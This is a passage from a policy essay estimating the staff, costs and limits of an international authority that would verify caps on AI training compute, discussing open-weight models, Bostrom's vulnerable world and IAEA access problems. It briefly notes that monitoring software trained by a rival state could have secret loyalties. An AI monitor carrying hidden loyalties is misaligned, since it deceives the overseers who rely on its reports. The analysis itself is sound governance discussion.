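Other duties would add less. If 50 chip factories needed the same constant presence, that would take 1,700 more people. Interviewing 30,000 researchers twice a year, with two interviewers spending a day on each, would take 120,000 working days, or 600 full-time staff. Including the staff for 1,000 data centres, the authority would employ about 36,000 people. At the IAEA's cost per employee, it would cost about €8 billion a year, a small fraction of what companies spend on AI data centres.

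The number of sites is the weakest part of this estimate, because half a million dollars' worth of chips fits in a single room and many universities and companies have that much. The authority would have to close small sites or move their chips, as the draft intends, or inspect them less often. But even 340,000 staff would be far fewer than the 80 million front-line officials in the earlier example of a world administration. An authority with this mandate would also be easier to control from the top than many national governments. In Williamson's model, with ten subordinates to each superior and 90% of the leader's intention passed on at each step, orders to 11,000 inspectors take about four steps and keep 66% of that intention, compared with 53% in a country of 80 million.

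An authority that needed 11,000 inspectors would be hard to create quickly. In the year to June 2025, 11 new inspectors completed the IAEA's six-month introductory course, and the authority would have to recruit far faster than that.

AI could help most by making constant human presence unnecessary. If software could reliably compare a data centre's electricity use, network traffic and chip records with its declared work, inspectors would need to come only for occasional visits and when the software raised an alert. For 1,000 sites, that could reduce the staff from 34,000 towards 620. But Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Neither would trust monitoring software that the other had trained, because it could have secret loyalties, which are also a danger in an AI civil service. Each would probably run its own software, and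 people would have to settle any disagreements between the two systems.

### How the limits would shrink

The estimate assumes that dangerous AI needs a great deal of compute, which may not remain true. Scher and colleagues cite research which found that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. To keep the same level of ability out of reach, the authority would have to divide its limit of 16 H100s by three every year.

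| Years of further research | Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100s | Cost at 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | $500,000 |
| 1 | 5.3 | $167,000 |
| 2 | 1.8 | $56,000 |
| 3 | 0.6 | $19,000 |
| 5 | 0.07 | $2,000 |

After five years the limit would be about the price of a good home computer. The trend could slow, or it could speed up as AI does more of the research. Progress is also uneven. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to almost two years of average progress.

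*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. An authority that only had to watch the most advanced projects would therefore find them easier to detect each year. One that had to keep everyone below a fixed level of AI capability would find this harder each year, because more people could reach that level with equipment they already owned.

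MIRI's draft bans publishing or testing new algorithms because the authority would otherwise eventually have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be morally undesirable even if it were. They admit that research bans are normally a bad idea, and this one sounds like the most intrusive part of the draft.

Control over training also comes too late once a developer has released a model's weights. OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train gpt-oss-120B, five times the draft's limit, and then let anyone download it. The model can run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The Next Web reported that in October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the model would fill 500 gigabytes and fit on seven H100s. People could run either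 model within the limit of 16 chips, and no authority could recall every copy.

Even if neither model is dangerous, a later open model might be. If it could help someone make a biological weapon, the authority would need to control how people used AI as well as how they trained it. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before such a model exists, because controlling use would be more invasive than controlling training.

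### The vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which bring both benefit and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Building a nuclear bomb requires rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made one by passing an electric current through metal between sheets of glass, in which case some of the world's billions of people would have used it.

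Bostrom argues that a civilisation in that position would need policing good enough to stop almost any individual and global governance good enough to stop any state. To show what such policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a device that continuously sends video and sound to AI systems, which pass anything suspicious to human officers. He recognises that this could help a despot, and offers it as a possible response to an extreme danger, not as a policy for the present.

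AI that runs on home computers would not necessarily be a black ball, because governments and companies would have far more compute than a lone attacker and might use better AI to repair software and detect new diseases. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks are much cheaper than the defence against them, and that a defence that would eventually work may arrive too late. The disagreement is mainly about particular technologies. Software companies can send a repair to millions of machines in a day, but no government can vaccinate the world that fast.

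If defence failed, the authority might still not need an enormous staff. Suppose a billion computers are powerful enough to be dangerous, each has to run monitoring software, and the software flags one in a thousand every year. AI would have removed most of the administrative burden, because 5,000 officers, each examining 200 computers a year, could examine all one million that were flagged.

But anyone who wanted to build a dangerous system would delete the software or assemble a computer without it. To prevent this, the authority would have to control the sale of every powerful computer, search homes in every country and overrule any government that refused. It would need most of a world state's coercive power, even if it ran no schools or courts. Whoever controlled the monitoring software could also use it to read a billion people's files. Cheap, powerful AI would therefore create a danger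 of despotism long before it brought back Rousseau's expensive tiers of officials.

### Getting inspectors through the door

Good administration cannot make a state admit inspectors. After military attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities began, the IAEA decided by the end of June 2025 to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons (IAEA 2026). A year later, its director general told the board that it still had no access to any of the declared facilities hit in the attacks (IAEA 2026). It had carried out only one routine inspection since February, at the Bushehr power plant.

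War explains part of this, but the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) accuses Iran of blocking verification everywhere except Bushehr and withholding the reports it owed. The agency could not verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) blames Iran's persistent lack of cooperation. More inspectors or better image recognition would not have given the agency access.

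The case also suggests that enforcement can backfire. Under MIRI's draft, states would first respond to a breach with diplomacy and sanctions, but could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. An attack might destroy a data centre but leave the authority knowing less than before, because the country could expel the inspectors and hide its remaining chips.

Great powers would also accept less oversight than the IAEA's wide membership suggests. In the five states that the nuclear treaty recognises as nuclear powers, the agency checks only selected facilities under voluntary agreements. Those states include the United States and China, where most of the world's AI compute is located. An AI authority would therefore need its most intrusive powers in two countries where nuclear inspectors' powers are among their weakest.

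Even states that accept inspection may not pay for it. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, members had not paid €124.2 million of the IAEA's regular budget for 2025, nearly a third of the total.

Past attempts to put powerful technologies under international control had limited success. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay, discusses the historian Waqar Zaidi's account of such plans for aviation and atomic energy between 1920 and 1950. Supporters imagined an international air force that would keep the peace, but many of the plans relied on national forces, often those of the planner's own country, under an international flag. Governments adopted neither scheme and settled for more modest oversight of civil aviation and nuclear power.

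MIRI's draft agreement is open to a similar suspicion. The United States and China would start as the only members of its governing council, and the draft deliberately limits how many countries must agree to a change. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who has power over AI and lets the council act quickly. But two governments could then set the agreement's limits and direct their enforcement against countries with no vote. This would be despotism in Kant's formal sense, though a narrow mandate would limit the harm. Scher and colleagues worry more about the alternative, a race to superintelligence that leaves perhaps one to ten people in control of it.

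### Where governments stand

Governments are nowhere near an agreement of this kind. *Silicon Sovereigns* cites a United Nations report which found that seven countries had joined all the prominent international efforts to govern AI that it examined, while more than a hundred had joined none. *Silicon Sovereigns* also describes how a series of AI safety summits that began in Britain in 2023 had come to resemble a trade fair at times by early 2025.

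After a US-China summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the US government had announced a dialogue between the two countries on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks recorded this.

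Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on training or an inspection by the other. Still, MIRI's researchers propose reaching their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. An incident channel could be one of these measures.

The United States is also trying to control compute without China's consent. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that cooperation might be unnecessary if strong chip controls and very strong security around model weights preserved America's lead. But such controls can only restrain other countries, so they give China no assurance about what American companies are building.

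An authority with a narrow mandate could solve most of its administrative problems with money, training and better monitoring tools. It could count new chips, staff a thousand sites and review their records. Hidden data centres are harder, because the authority would need intelligence gathering as well as staff to find them, and inspectors would have to get inside to prove what they do. Access, funding and compliance after a breach all depend on states' consent, which AI does little to secure.

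The coalition could probably pressure a small country into complying. If the United States or China broke the agreement, the other could impose sanctions, abandon its own limits or risk a war. Only an authority with more force than either could compel them both. That authority would hold the supreme power that defines a world state, even if it had only 36,000 inspectors and office staff.
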